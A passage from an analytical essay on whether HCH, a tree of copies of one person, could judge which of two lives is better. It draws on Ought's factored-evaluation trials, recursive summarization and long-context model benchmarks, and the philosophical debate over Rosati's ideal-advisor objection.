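These modest figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data, separately for each depth. The top row gives some idea of how much this can raise accuracy. Judges who saw only the claim were guessing, with a median estimate of 50% for both true and false claims, yet their accuracy is still slightly above one half. Three other settings reported for depth 2 gave accuracies between 0.55 and 0.67. The trial also didn't show that depth 2 was better than depth 1, even though some depth-2 judges had more text to read.

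There is better evidence that the judges could spot bad arguments. With scores taken at the 25th percentile, nine of the false claims had at least one step that scored below 25%, compared with one of the true claims.

The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and they were credulous, on average giving even false claims more than a 50% chance of being true. The best setting at depth 2 used the 1st percentile of their estimates, which in practice means relying on the most sceptical judge of each step. Copies of Hugh would disagree less than strangers do, which would reduce the noise but might also leave no sceptic among them, so the root copy should tell some copies to look for faults.

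The judges had an easier job than Hugh's copies in one important respect, because experts who had read the whole review decided what the judges would see. These experts worked for Ought and chose claims that suited a two-level tree. In HCH nobody has read everything, so the copies have to find the revealing passages as well as judge them.

### What the quotes left out

To study the mistakes, the researchers used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. With these settings the method accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones.

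In six of the twelve, the evidence for the claim was ambiguous or indirect. One review describes a film about a decent woman called Ruth, who puts up with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, sits in traffic behind a truck belching smoke, and has a stranger in a bar give away the plot of her new book. The paragraph as a whole is favourable, but a judge who sees only one sentence of it learns little about how good the film is.

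This resembles the biography that convinces Hugh a man wasted his gifts, although that judgment appears on no page. But the evidence is slight. Ought attributes only one of the six rejections to indirect evidence alone, and for the other five it also lists another cause, such as a badly worded claim. The paragraph about Ruth is also under 150 words, so a judge who could read four times as much quoted text would have seen all of it. Hugh's copies can read all day, so they would have no trouble with Ruth, but they would struggle to judge a quality that takes decades to show.

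Irony and figurative language contributed to three of the nine false acceptances. One claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes described the activists as "rich kids" and "slumming brats", by which the critic meant immature people in their twenties. Someone who reads only the quotes will probably believe the claim, but the full review shows otherwise, since one of the activists has a college degree. The second expert couldn't rebut the claim because the clues were scattered across the review and wouldn't fit into 200 characters. Similarly, a copy who reads only one of Hugh's letters could take a bitter joke literally.

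A more common problem was that judges didn't notice what was missing, which played a part in eight of the nine false acceptances. In one case, the claim was that a critic was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the critic emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Judges found this convincing, but the critic was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and none of the subclaims connected the excitement to the politics. The second expert could reply only with quotes, which can't show that something is absent from a review.

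Hugh's copies could easily make this mistake. A copy who learns that a man paid for his children's education, wrote to them every week and left them his house may well agree that he was a good father, without noticing that none of the reports mentions him spending time with them. But this is also the easiest of the mistakes to fix. Before reading the evidence, a copy can list what a good father does. Another copy can object in his own words. Ought similarly proposed letting experts in future trials rebut a step with claims as well as quotes.

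### Would a larger tree help?

Ought expected larger trees to do better. With more levels, an expert could add a subclaim that the critic sympathises with Ruth, support it with several quotes, and then argue that a critic who sympathises with her probably likes the film. Smaller steps should also leave less room for mistakes.

Ought had not tried any of its remedies when it reported the trial, and there is no sign that it did later. The later posts it lists are about fundraising, forecasting and Elicit, its AI research assistant. Owain Evans (2020), one of the researchers, announced the trial on LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, where Wei Dai later commented that the results didn't seem very conclusive and that he couldn't find the further experiments Ought had talked about. In its *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in August 2022,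 Ought said that its findings had seemed brittle and highly dependent on the task. When a trial failed, it was hard to know whether the method didn't work or the task needed to be simpler.

Making the tree larger may not help by itself, because every step is a chance to reject a true claim by mistake. Suppose judges wrongly reject a sound step 10% of the time, independently of one another. A sound argument with five steps would then be accepted 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and one with forty steps 1.5% of the time. For the longer argument to be accepted as often as the shorter one, the error rate per step would have to fall to about 1.3%. Larger trees therefore help only if splitting a step makes the pieces much easier to judge. Having more people judge each step reduces random errors, but not errors caused by all of them lacking the same context.

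Ought never had its judges read the reviews, so the trial doesn't show how much they lost by seeing only pieces. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) made that comparison for translation, the skill that Dai used as his example. Professional translators chose between a human and a machine translation of Chinese news, sometimes for single sentences and sometimes for whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences. One group judged which version better conveyed the meaning of the original. Leaving out ties, they preferred the human version in 86 of 189 judgments of sentences, which is consistent with no preference, and in 104 of 178 judgments of articles, which is a statistically significant preference.

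In one article the machine translated an app's name three ways, as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A translator who sees only one sentence can't notice the inconsistency. The copies in a tree could catch it if each one reported the names he came across, but someone would have to think to ask for them. The human version also connected its sentences better, which is harder to put in a report. Reading eight sentences together changed the result, but the effect was moderate. Support for the human version rose from 46% to 58%, and the translators often disagreed with one another.

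### Ninety seconds, ten minutes

Ought had started with a more ambitious task, in which people produced answers piece by piece instead of checking arguments someone else had written. In late 2018 it ran seven one-hour sessions on Mosaic, a web app that shows each participant one small part of a tree of questions. In each session, seven to ten people mostly answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test. They generally had ninety seconds for each part. Ought found that a question one person can answer in five to ten minutes took the group at least an hour or two, so they finished only a few. It thought they could have solved many or all of the rest with more time, and cautiously concluded that dividing the work was "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard."

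In 2019 Ought switched to having people evaluate answers, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with Sudoku. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game in which a judge had to work out what a critic thought of a music album. The judge could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the critic's review proposed different answers, and one of them was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, but the experts disagreed about those answers too, so each question went to a new judge, who could also ask questions. Ought could not show that the honest answer reliably won. In one tree of questions, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a verdict.

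In a second app, Relay, people worked in sequence instead of in a tree. Each person spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming puzzle, then left their notes and code for the next. Ought counted 281 turns, in which the players solved four of the 40 puzzles. The low success rate partly reflects limited time and skill. The average puzzle received about seven turns, or seventy minutes, while a single player would have needed between twenty and ninety minutes, and some of the players couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either.

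Some players opened ten pages of notes and spent their whole turn reading them. In the longest chain, which had 41 players, a mistake in one line of code survived to the end because nobody had time to understand the program well enough to find it. Players made the most progress when someone before them had left a clear task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that they could do without understanding the whole puzzle. Someone could likewise find out from a bundle of letters whether two people were close without knowing the rest of their lives, but would need that knowledge to decide what the friendship meant in a life of eighty years.

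A project at Carnegie Mellon University went better. *Big Thinking in Small Pieces* (Spice, 2016) describes how people with no special expertise researched and wrote coherent reports together, though none of them saw the big picture. Their success depended on a computer program that sorted and organised what they found. The program could handle all the material at once, which no copy in Hugh's tree can do.

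### Do these failures count against copies?

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks nobody needed these trials to know that people are bad at dividing up hard problems. He argued this in a 2022 post that he described as a deliberately one-sided rant. A Relay player had told him that the notes were mostly useless, and that in the end one person would ignore them and solve the whole puzzle in a few minutes.

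Wentworth's main evidence comes from ordinary business. A business owner knows what he wants from a contract, and his lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expects an owner who is also an expert in contract law to write a better contract than the two of them would together. He expects this even though people have had centuries, and plenty of financial incentive, to make such collaboration work just as well. Knowledge is split in a similar way in Hugh's tree, where the root copy knows what he is trying to decide and a copy far below knows what is in the diary.

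Dai, who is sceptical of HCH himself, thought Wentworth was too confident. Employees have different interests, which economists blame for much of the inefficiency of organisations. Employees also cost money, so a company can't keep adding people to coordinate the others. Copies of Hugh share the same interests, and extra copies cost nothing. Dai asked why a tree with both advantages should fail the way companies do.

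Wentworth answered that he had worked in startups of about twenty people who basically shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He also expects honest copies to pass on whatever strikes them most, so the catchiest messages would travel furthest in a large tree, whether or not they are true. When copies evaluate a life, a touching deathbed letter could reach the root copy while thirty years of quiet kindness do not.

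Ought's error analysis suggests that Dai is right about some failures and Wentworth about others. Free labour would help with missing evidence, since the tree could assign a copy to every gap that another copy might have overlooked. But the judges who took "slumming brats" literally had no interests of their own at stake. They needed to see more of the review, and a hundred more judges with the same quotes would probably have made the same mistake.

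Another defence of HCH is that nobody should have expected such small trials to succeed. Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, predicted before anyone had played Relay that ten minutes a turn would be too short for the harder puzzles. He never expected a small number of people to solve difficult tasks in this way without further tricks, and he doesn't think Ought did either. The proposals involve trees with a billion copies or far more, which could use methods that no company could afford. This is a fair defence, but it also means we would have learned little about large trees from a success in a small trial. No one can hire a billion people, which is one reason later researchers have turned to language models.

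### A trial with lives

None of these trials asked anyone to judge a life, and no published trial appears to have done so. Such a trial would be feasible with short biographies. Researchers could prepare twenty pairs of 2,500-word lives, cut each life into ten pieces, change the names and places, and shuffle all 400 pieces together. Each participant first writes down what he would want to know about a life, then answers those questions for one piece at a time. He stands in for all of Hugh's copies, and with forty lives mixed together he has little chance of reassembling any of them. Later he receives his own answers, sorted by life, and says which life in each pair was better. A month after that, he reads both lives in full and judges again.

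At two minutes per piece, the first stage would take about thirteen hours, and reading the complete lives would take another seven. Thirty participants would provide 600 comparisons, many more than Ought's 49 trees. If the researchers also want to test a formula for combining the answers, they should choose it in advance.

There should be three kinds of pair. In the first, one life would contain more good years. In the second, the good years would be equal, but only one man's success would grow out of his failures. In the third, the lives would differ in something like tenderness, which no single passage reveals. If the participants' two verdicts agreed for the first two kinds but not for the third, that would be evidence that some values show only in a response to the whole life.

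Participants should also read some of the pairs in full twice, because Rozin and Stellar's students were not fully consistent when they rated the same life twice. A tree can't be expected to match a participant's verdicts better than he matches them himself. The full reading should not automatically count as correct either. When a participant's full and piecewise verdicts differ, he should see the reasons he gave for each and say which he stands by. He might choose the piecewise verdict if, for example, he had ignored thirty happy years when he read the whole life.

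One more version of the experiment would test whether a summary of the whole life could make up for what the copies lose. *Context Trees* (Verroios and Bernstein, 2014) describes a method for finding the most important scenes in a novel or film when no worker sees all of it. Workers summarise the parts and combine these into a summary of the whole, which other workers use to judge each scene. Participants could likewise have a summary of the whole life beside them as they read each piece. If this brought their verdicts into line with their full readings, the pieces had lacked only context, and Hugh's tree could supply it by sending a summary back down to the copies at the bottom. But if a participant saw the tenderness in both full readings, stood by that judgment, and still missed it in the pieces with the summary in front of him, Hugh would have good reason to think that his copies would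 miss it too.

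## Do AI systems judge long works better whole or in pieces?

A language model could take part in this trial without the shuffling or the month's wait, because it has no record of earlier runs unless someone supplies one. Researchers can therefore give it a whole book once and the same book in a hundred pieces, then compare the answers. All the runs come from one model, much as all the copies in HCH come from one person, and researchers can afford far more runs than Ought could afford people.

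Dividing a task usually adds computation, so when a model judges a long work better in pieces, the extra computation may be the reason. If it judges the work equally well whole or in pieces, this shows only that the information it needed survived the division. A copy of Hugh felt envy when he read about the winter over the bakery. A model's score cannot show whether a felt response like that would survive, because the model may reach its answers without having one.

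### Summaries of summaries

The early results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were much weaker than today's. OpenAI built a tree to summarise novels, with Christiano among the researchers. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes how a version of GPT-3 summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. GPT-3 could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, so each run's input was one passage and as many summaries of earlier passages as would fit.

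For the main test, two people read each of 40 popular books, wrote their own summaries, and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%, but people's summaries were clearly better on average. These judgments of quality came from people who had read the whole book. But GPT-3 couldn't read a whole book at once, so nobody knows how much of the shortfall came from dividing the work.

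Wu and colleagues reported that the summaries often read like lists of events. Some mistakes came from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance. The model was given only that passage and described the request as a marriage proposal. A copy who could see the rest of the chapter would easily correct this. The researchers were more worried about love or resentment that builds up through small details, each too minor to get into a chapter summary. This is the same problem as the tenderness that no single passage reveals, and Wu and colleagues raised it even though they were trying to make division work.

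They also printed summaries of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*. The highest-rated human summary describes his mother and grandmother, his marriage, and the strain that politics put on it. The highest-rated summary from their best kind of model covers the healthcare law, an oil spill and the raid on Osama bin Laden, and doesn't mention anyone in his family. It is a fair summary of a presidency, but a copy of Hugh who read only this summary could hardly judge how good Obama's life was for him. This is only one book, and later models may do much better.

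Ought also moved from experiments with people to experiments with models. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) asked a model whether each of 48 medical trials had used a placebo. The model was right 69% of the time with the whole paper in a single prompt, and 98% of the time after the researchers divided the task. In part of the divided task, the model followed the researchers' own reasoning by first identifying each group of patients and then checking whether one of them had received a placebo. But almost all the gain came from a cruder method, which was to ask about every paragraph and pool the answers. A simple program that searched for words like "placebo" scored 94%.

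This question has a checkable answer, which usually depends on a sentence or two that the model must not miss. The extra runs helped because they made sure the model looked at every paragraph. Scores on the harder task of describing the placebo rose from 30% to 65%, though on only 20 trials, while the keyword program scored 10%. The researchers also had the right answers while they refined how to divide the task, and Hugh would not have such answers.

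### Models that call themselves

The closest thing to HCH in current use is a model that can run itself on parts of a text. In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), the long text stays outside the model. The root run receives the text's length and a short opening passage. It then writes a program that cuts the text up, sends the pieces to other runs with a question, and stores their answers. In deeper versions, those runs can divide their pieces again. In HCH every copy is as able as the root, but the main tests used GPT-5 for the root run and GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, for the runs below it.

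One test asked GPT-5 a question about a long list of questions, which it had to sort by type to find the answer. GPT-5 scored 44% when it read the whole list at once and 56% when it could send pieces to other model runs. When it could write programs but not send out pieces, it scored only 36%, so the programs alone don't explain the gain. Extra spending doesn't seem to explain it either. Dividing the list cost about three times as much as a single reading, but two other methods, which gave GPT-5 the whole text and then let it search or run programs, cost even more and scored 38% and 40%.

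In a harder test, the model had to list all the pairs of entries that met some condition, which is like checking 3,160 pairs of years for a success that redeems a failure. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the list whole, 43.9 with programs alone, 58 with one level of further runs and 76 with three. Programs account for more than half of the improvement and further division for the rest, although the test had only 20 questions. These results are good evidence that a tree can apply a rule about pairs when someone has stated it.

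How well a model does on a long task depends heavily on who decides how to divide it. On a set of long problems whose parts depend on one another, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% when it could call itself, and 65.6% when Zhang and colleagues also gave it hints about how to split the problems. On the mathematics problems, its score fell from 26% alone to 5.6% when it divided them without hints, but rose to 32% with hints. Hugh's root copy can ask other copies how to split up a life, but none of them has split one up before.

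*LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same design with a newer model, GPT-5.6-sol, on four tasks with checkable answers. The model had to get everything right to score. The table gives the accuracy and the average cost per attempt.

| Task | Read whole | Divided among further runs |
|---|---|---|
| Find 15 memos that contradict the others | 44% ($1.17) | 92% ($7.23) |
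| Find five people who meet several conditions | 58% ($0.69) | 44% ($0.66) |
| Trace an eight-step calculation | 94% ($0.65) | 76% ($1.47) |
| Match programs that do the same thing | 44% ($0.78) | 2% ($7.86) |

Division more than doubled the score on the memos, even though no memo looks wrong on its own. For example, one memo says that Ms Lee teaches Algebra 101, another that she teaches on Monday morning, and a third that the Algebra 101 teacher is busy on Friday afternoon instead. A run can report the few plain facts in each memo without knowing which ones will matter. But a method that collected the facts in one table and checked them with a short program scored 100% for $0.58, so neither heavy spending nor a tree of runs was necessary.

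On the last task, dividing the work cost ten times as much as reading everything at once, and it almost always failed. The lower runs worked out what each program seemed to be for and grouped similar ones together. But many programs in the test were nearly identical. For example, one might count the values above a target, and another the values equal to or above it. A short description can easily fit both, and the root run still had too many candidates to compare. Hugh's tree could make the same mistake with two friendships that different copies both describe as close, if nobody thinks to report what distinguishes them.

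### A million correct steps

A longer tree also creates more opportunities for error. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, dealt with this by having runs of a model vote on each step. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each run proposed a single move, and the system kept sampling new runs for that move until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. It also discarded answers that were badly formatted or showed other warning signs. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

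If a single run is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong answer it might give, the vote is right with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

Suppose each move has a 99% chance of being correct. Without voting, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is practically zero. Requiring a three-vote lead for each move raises it to about 34%, and requiring a four-vote lead raises it to about 99%. Voting takes extra computation, but it works here because the steps are so small. Voting between complete solutions would be useless if every solution contained a mistake.

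Voting partly answers the worry that a sound argument with forty steps will fail because judges make a random mistake at one of them. But voting makes things worse when most runs make the same mistake. If 60% of readers take a bitter joke literally, voting until one interpretation leads by four votes will produce the literal one about 84% of the time.

The Towers of Hanoi is also unusually easy to divide. Meyerson and colleagues fixed the steps in advance, and each run needs only the positions of the disks and a rule for choosing moves to continue from the previous one. Nobody has found a similarly complete summary for the first forty years of a life.

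### Reading a whole novel

Novels resemble lives more than disks do. For *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) asked readers of recent novels to write pairs of nearly identical claims, one true and one false. A model scored only if it judged both claims in a pair correctly, so guessing would get 25% of pairs right. GPT-4o got 55.8% right with the whole book and 49.7% with only the 50 excerpts most relevant to the claim. On a smaller set of pairs used for both methods, the figures were 58.2% and 51%. Other readers of the same books judged 148 of 152 single claims correctly.

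For a sample of the pairs, readers also noted how much of the book was needed to check them. Nearly half (47.9%) required reasoning about the whole book, and only 12.4% depended on one or two sentences. The models averaged 41.6% on the whole-book claims and 59.8% on the sentence-level claims, although they had the full text in both cases. Likewise, giving a judge the full record of a life may not be enough for it to understand that life.

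By 2026 the best models gained more than weaker ones from reading the whole text. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,124 questions about 103 full-length novels. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 79.6% correctly when it read the whole novel and 60.6% when it could only search for passages, up to eight times per question. The weaker GPT-4.1-mini scored about 50% either way. Reading the whole seems to help only a reader who can keep track of it, and the same may be true of a root copy given eight million words to read.

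These are checkable questions about the story. The comparison is unfair to HCH because eight searches return at most 24 short excerpts, or about 5% of an average English novel in the collection, while a tree of copies would read every page. The model that read the whole novel also processed far more text, so its advantage comes partly from more computation. Du and colleagues have shown that a few well-chosen passages can't replace a novel, but reports on every chapter might do better.

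Models still lose track of long stories. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (2026) tested whether seven models could report a novel's plot, its setting and characters, and how much time passes in it. None remained reliable beyond 64,000 tokens, or roughly 50,000 words. The condensed lives that Hugh's root copy might read are about that long. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was equally accurate on short and long novels in the SagaScale test, so the limit depends on the model and the question.

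### Checklists and overall grades

Researchers often use models to grade writing, either by asking for one overall verdict or by asking about each criterion in a list, called a rubric. Hugh's root copy faces the same choice when he decides whether to rely on separate scores for work, friendship and health. *Prosa* (Malaquias Jr. et al., 2026) gives the usual argument for criteria, that answering one narrow question is easier for a judge than weighing everything at once. It also cites work in which finer criteria made model judges more accurate.

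*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result for lawyers. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 realistic legal tasks at three levels of quality, which they set by changing its instructions. Practising lawyers scored some answers against a detailed rubric and compared others in pairs, choosing the one they preferred overall. The average correlation between their rankings and the intended order was .908 for the comparisons and .150 for the rubric. The comparisons also took less than half the time, so their advantage didn't come from more work. Models that graded the same answers showed the same pattern.

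The gap is smaller for single judgments, where the better answer won 66.9% of the time in comparisons and 54.2% with the rubric. The test also assumes that the instructions produced three levels of quality. The lawyers scored one answer at a time with the rubric but saw two answers when they gave a preference, so part of the advantage may come from comparing. Hugh's tree can keep that part, because one copy can read about friendship in both lives and say which is better. If the rest comes from seeing the whole document, the tree would lose it.

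Results for school essays are mixed. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, measured how closely two older models agreed with human graders, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Both models graded one set of argumentative essays with three sample essays to guide them. GPT-4o agreed with the human graders more on each of five separate criteria (.472 to .554) than on the overall grade (.387). Llama 3.1 agreed with them slightly less on the criteria (.487 to .552) than on the overall grade (.571).

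Huynh and colleagues combined the criteria by counting one essay as better than another only if it was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This cautious rule tended to lower agreement with people's overall grades. It would also give Hugh no answer, since the life abroad is better for work but worse for friendship than the life at home.

The choice of criteria can matter much more than whether a model considers them separately. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) describes a test in which a model used six hand-written checks to grade correct and flawed reports. The model accepted 95.8% of the correct reports when it answered each check separately and 97.9% when it read the checks as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, and it caught every flaw both ways. With a set of model-written checks, it accepted almost none of the correct reports. In a related test, allowing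 a report to fail one check instead of none raised the share of correct reports accepted from 5.6% to 69.4%, with no new judgments. Similarly, the root copy in Hugh's tree could have perfect reports and still reach a bad verdict because he asked the wrong ten questions or combined the answers badly.

A rubric also counts only the qualities it lists. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three undergraduates used a 100-point rubric to score six essays by Korean students and 24 by language models. The models' essays scored higher overall, but the study attributes this to what the rubric rewarded and warns against concluding that they were better in every respect. The sample was small, and the graders disagreed with one another. None of these trials graded fiction or memoirs by whether readers preferred them as a whole, which would be the closest test to judging a life.

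### Real life stories

*Personality Prediction from Life Stories using Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could predict people's scores on a personality questionnaire from interviews about their lives. The 1,408 people interviewed were aged 55 to 64 and described their lives since the age of 18 in four chapters. The transcripts average 2,513 words, almost exactly the length that would suit a trial with short biographies, so a researcher could use them to run that trial on a model. The questionnaire scores gave the study an answer to check predictions against, but they don't show which life was better.

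*Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), a study done with psychologists, found biases in models' summaries of long interviews about people's lives, including stereotypes against men expressing emotion. If a model with this bias read Hugh's diary from the winter over the bakery, it might report the failed business but leave out the shame and the sense of freedom, and nothing in its summary would show the runs above it that anything was missing.

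## Does having no all-knowing copy avoid the objection to an ideal advisor?

Even if every report in Hugh's tree is complete and unbiased, someone still has to judge which of his two lives is better. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argued that when lives differ enough, no single person could be in a position to judge this. She was objecting to the ideal advisor, who knows every life from the inside. No copy of Hugh knows even one life that way, so HCH may seem to avoid her objection.

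### An advisor with no character

Rosati gives the examples of choosing between a religious and a secular life, between the arts and business, and between cultivating one's intellect and one's empathy. People facing such choices often think they could decide well if only they knew what each life would be like for them. They imagine a bird's-eye view that takes in everything they would see as the person living each life.

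Norlin (1995) explains the problem with this view by contrasting the choice of a life with the choice of an ice cream flavor. Someone who chooses licorice over peach has the same tastes afterwards. But a woman who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness is choosing which of her sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. She could fully appreciate either life only if she were already the right sort of person for it.

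The argument has four steps.

1. An advisor can compare two lives only if she fully appreciates both.
2. Fully appreciating some lives takes a particular character, and the characters that two lives take may conflict.
3. If the advisor has a settled character of her own, she can't fully appreciate both of two such lives.
4. If she can change her character to suit each life, like a chameleon, she has none of her own from which to prefer one of them.

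So some pairs of lives cannot be compared from any single standpoint. Shemmer explains that experiencing an event from one point of view excludes experiencing it from a conflicting one, so a fully informed person would have to be in "an impossible position".

Hugh's lives could easily be such a pair. Abroad, he learns not to mind what people think of him, because otherwise he would have gone home after the first bankruptcy. At home, he becomes a father who can tell what sort of day his daughter has had from the way she closes a door. The man abroad would find the father's life stifling, and the father would think him cold. Policies raise the same problem, because after twenty years of always putting work before friends, Hugh might no longer be able to miss them.

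Norlin thinks Rosati has shown only that trying to imagine an ideal advisor leads to vexing problems, not that such an advisor is impossible. The fourth step does look weak. A good actor can play a saint in the afternoon and a murderer in the evening, and still have a view about which he would rather be. Rosati could answer that the actor keeps his own character throughout and never fully shares the murderer's outlook. That may be true, but then people can apparently compare outlooks without fully sharing them, and she would need to defend the first step instead.

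Norlin also points out that Rosati's argument applies only to accounts that require complete information. He compares goodness to colour. On a standard view, a thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person in certain conditions. Similarly, a life might be better for Hugh if it would look better to him when he is well informed, and "well informed" could mean knowing everything he is capable of knowing. Rosati might accept this kind of account, since she writes of ordinary good conditions, in which a person isn't in distress and knows the available information.

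HCH could meet this standard, as it could Fumagalli's standard for informed preferences. The tree would do the research and Hugh would make the decision. But if Hugh suspects that he would have chosen differently had he been capable of knowing more, the standard gives him no answer. That worry is what led philosophers to the ideal advisor.

### Two timekeepers

A defender of HCH may hope to do better than that. Rosati assumes that whoever prefers one life to the other must appreciate both, but in Hugh's tree these tasks can be divided among copies. One copy spends his day reading the father's diaries, and another reads the diaries of the man abroad. Neither has to appreciate both lives, so neither has to be a chameleon. Every copy remains an ordinary Hugh who can judge from his own character.

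Some comparisons do work this way. If two athletes run the same distance in different cities, nobody has to watch both races to find out who was faster. A timekeeper in each city reads a stopwatch, and a clerk compares the two numbers. The clerk doesn't need to know anything about running, but a second must be the same length in both cities.

In Hugh's tree, too, some copy has to compare the lives. The root copy can compare summaries of them, try to appreciate both lives himself, or apply a rule to scores that other copies have given.

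Suppose Hugh, at thirty, compares one-page summaries of the two lives. In the summary of the life at home, he reads that the father counted reading to his children at bedtime among the best things he ever did. Hugh has never read a child to sleep, and the sentence doesn't move him. In the summary of the life abroad, he reads about freedom, which he already wants, so he picks that life without having appreciated either one. Sobel imagines never having tasted pineapple and having no desire to, though he would love it if he did. Hugh's indifference to bedtime stories doesn't show that fatherhood would do him no good, any more than Sobel's indifference shows that about pineapple.

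The copies below could add their own responses to the summaries. The copy with the father's diaries writes that he expected to be bored and was deeply moved. The other copy writes that he was exhilarated. The root copy, who has felt neither response, then has to decide whether being moved by one life counts for more than being exhilarated by the other.

If he reads both lives himself, in condensed versions of 50,000 words each, he gets closer. But if he could see each life as the man living it does, he would have the same problem as Rosati's advisor, because he would need the father's attentiveness and the other man's indifference to opinion at once. He is more likely to appreciate each life only partially, as people do when they read novels, from the standpoint of Hugh at thirty. This may be enough when one life is much better than the other. In a close case, his standpoint could decide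 the result, because he is childless and longs to travel, and so starts out nearer to one life than to the other. Hugh could have half of the root copies read the father's life first and half read it second. This would reveal any effect of order, but it wouldn't correct a leaning that all the copies share.

### Whose points are bigger?

That leaves the rule. Suppose each copy immerses himself in one life, reads a summary of the other, and scores both out of ten.

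| | Life at home | Life abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Copy immersed in the life at home | 9 | 4 |
| Copy immersed in the life abroad | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 14 | 11 |

The life at home wins by three points. But perhaps the second copy, after a day with a man who expects very little, has become a cautious marker, and one of his points means as much as three of the first copy's. If we multiply his scores by three, they become 15 and 21, and the life abroad wins by 25 to 24. In general, if one of his points is worth k of the other copy's, the life at home leads by

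(9 − 4) − k(7 − 5) = 5 − 2k,

so it loses whenever k is greater than 2.5. Multiplying all of a man's scores by the same positive number changes none of his preferences. So the copies' choices can't reveal what k is.

Economists have the same difficulty when they compare different people's well-being. In a note, Rosati reports that the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who cites Sidgwick as an earlier proponent of the view, thinks the problem arises just as much within one person.

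A common fix is to stretch each copy's scores so that his worst option gets 0 and his best gets 10. With only two lives, each copy gives 10 to a different life and 0 to the other, so the lives tie. A third life can break the tie, but the winner then depends on which third life Hugh includes, even if he has no interest in living it. Suppose the copies also consider a career in the army, which the first copy scores at 3 and the second at 0. After stretching, home beats abroad by 17.1 to 11.7. If they instead consider a monastery, which the first scores at 0 and the second at 4, abroad beats home by 14.4 to 13.3.

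Hugh could also fix the rule in advance. In the comments on the essay by crazy88 and a co-author, Shmi proposed scoring each simulated life by a weighted average of things like longevity, happiness and influence on the world. The original person could then pick any life he found acceptable from, say, the top ten. Another commenter replied that someone who already has such a well-defined rule doesn't need the rest of the procedure. This is almost true for Hugh, who would still need copies to find out how long and how happy each life was, but wouldn't need any of them to appreciate it.

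### Can one Hugh take up both lives?

Since the copies share Hugh's memories, they can agree to score lives against periods they all remember. A 3 might be the month after Hugh failed his exams, and an 8 the summer after he left school. If both copies apply these marks in the same way, k is 1 and the totals are meaningful.

However, this works only while the copies stay alike, and the lives were supposed to need different characters. Murphy restates Rosati's view that the information a person would need to assess different ways of life would transform her. Suppose the copy with the diaries from abroad is transformed, and by evening he no longer minds what people think. Failing his exams was painful mainly because he was ashamed, so the memory now seems less bad and his 3 no longer means what it did. If he isn't transformed, his 3 means the same as before, but he hasn't seen the life abroad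 as the man living it does. A copy who changes more to suit a life may appreciate it better, but his scores become harder to compare with anyone else's.

To allow for the change, the root copy must already have some idea of how good the life is. If he reduces a 9 to a 7 because the copy who gave it got carried away, he needs that idea to know that 7 is the right number. Shemmer considers a similar adjustment by an ideal advisor who has drunk many good wines and wants expensive ones. The advisor doesn't want his ordinary self to want them, because he knows that his ordinary self, with a less developed palate, wouldn't enjoy them enough to justify the price. Shemmer objects that this adjustment relies on the notions of pleasure and well-being that the theory was meant to explain.

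A day's reading seldom changes anyone very much, so the copies' mistakes will mostly come from being too much like Hugh as he is now. This hardly matters if he is choosing between two jobs in the same city, since he can probably already appreciate both, but it matters a great deal if one of the lives would develop a capacity he lacks. Norlin gives the example of a person who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor can grasp how uncomfortable this makes them only by empathising with them. A copy of Hugh with little empathy might read all the letters his sister sent to the man abroad and report only that she wrote often, because he had not grasped how she felt.

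Mill thought that people with more developed capacities make better judges because they know both sides. A more sympathetic copy would notice that the sister was hurt. But he might not be able to see how restful it is never to notice such things, and if Rosati is right, that restfulness is part of what the other life is like.

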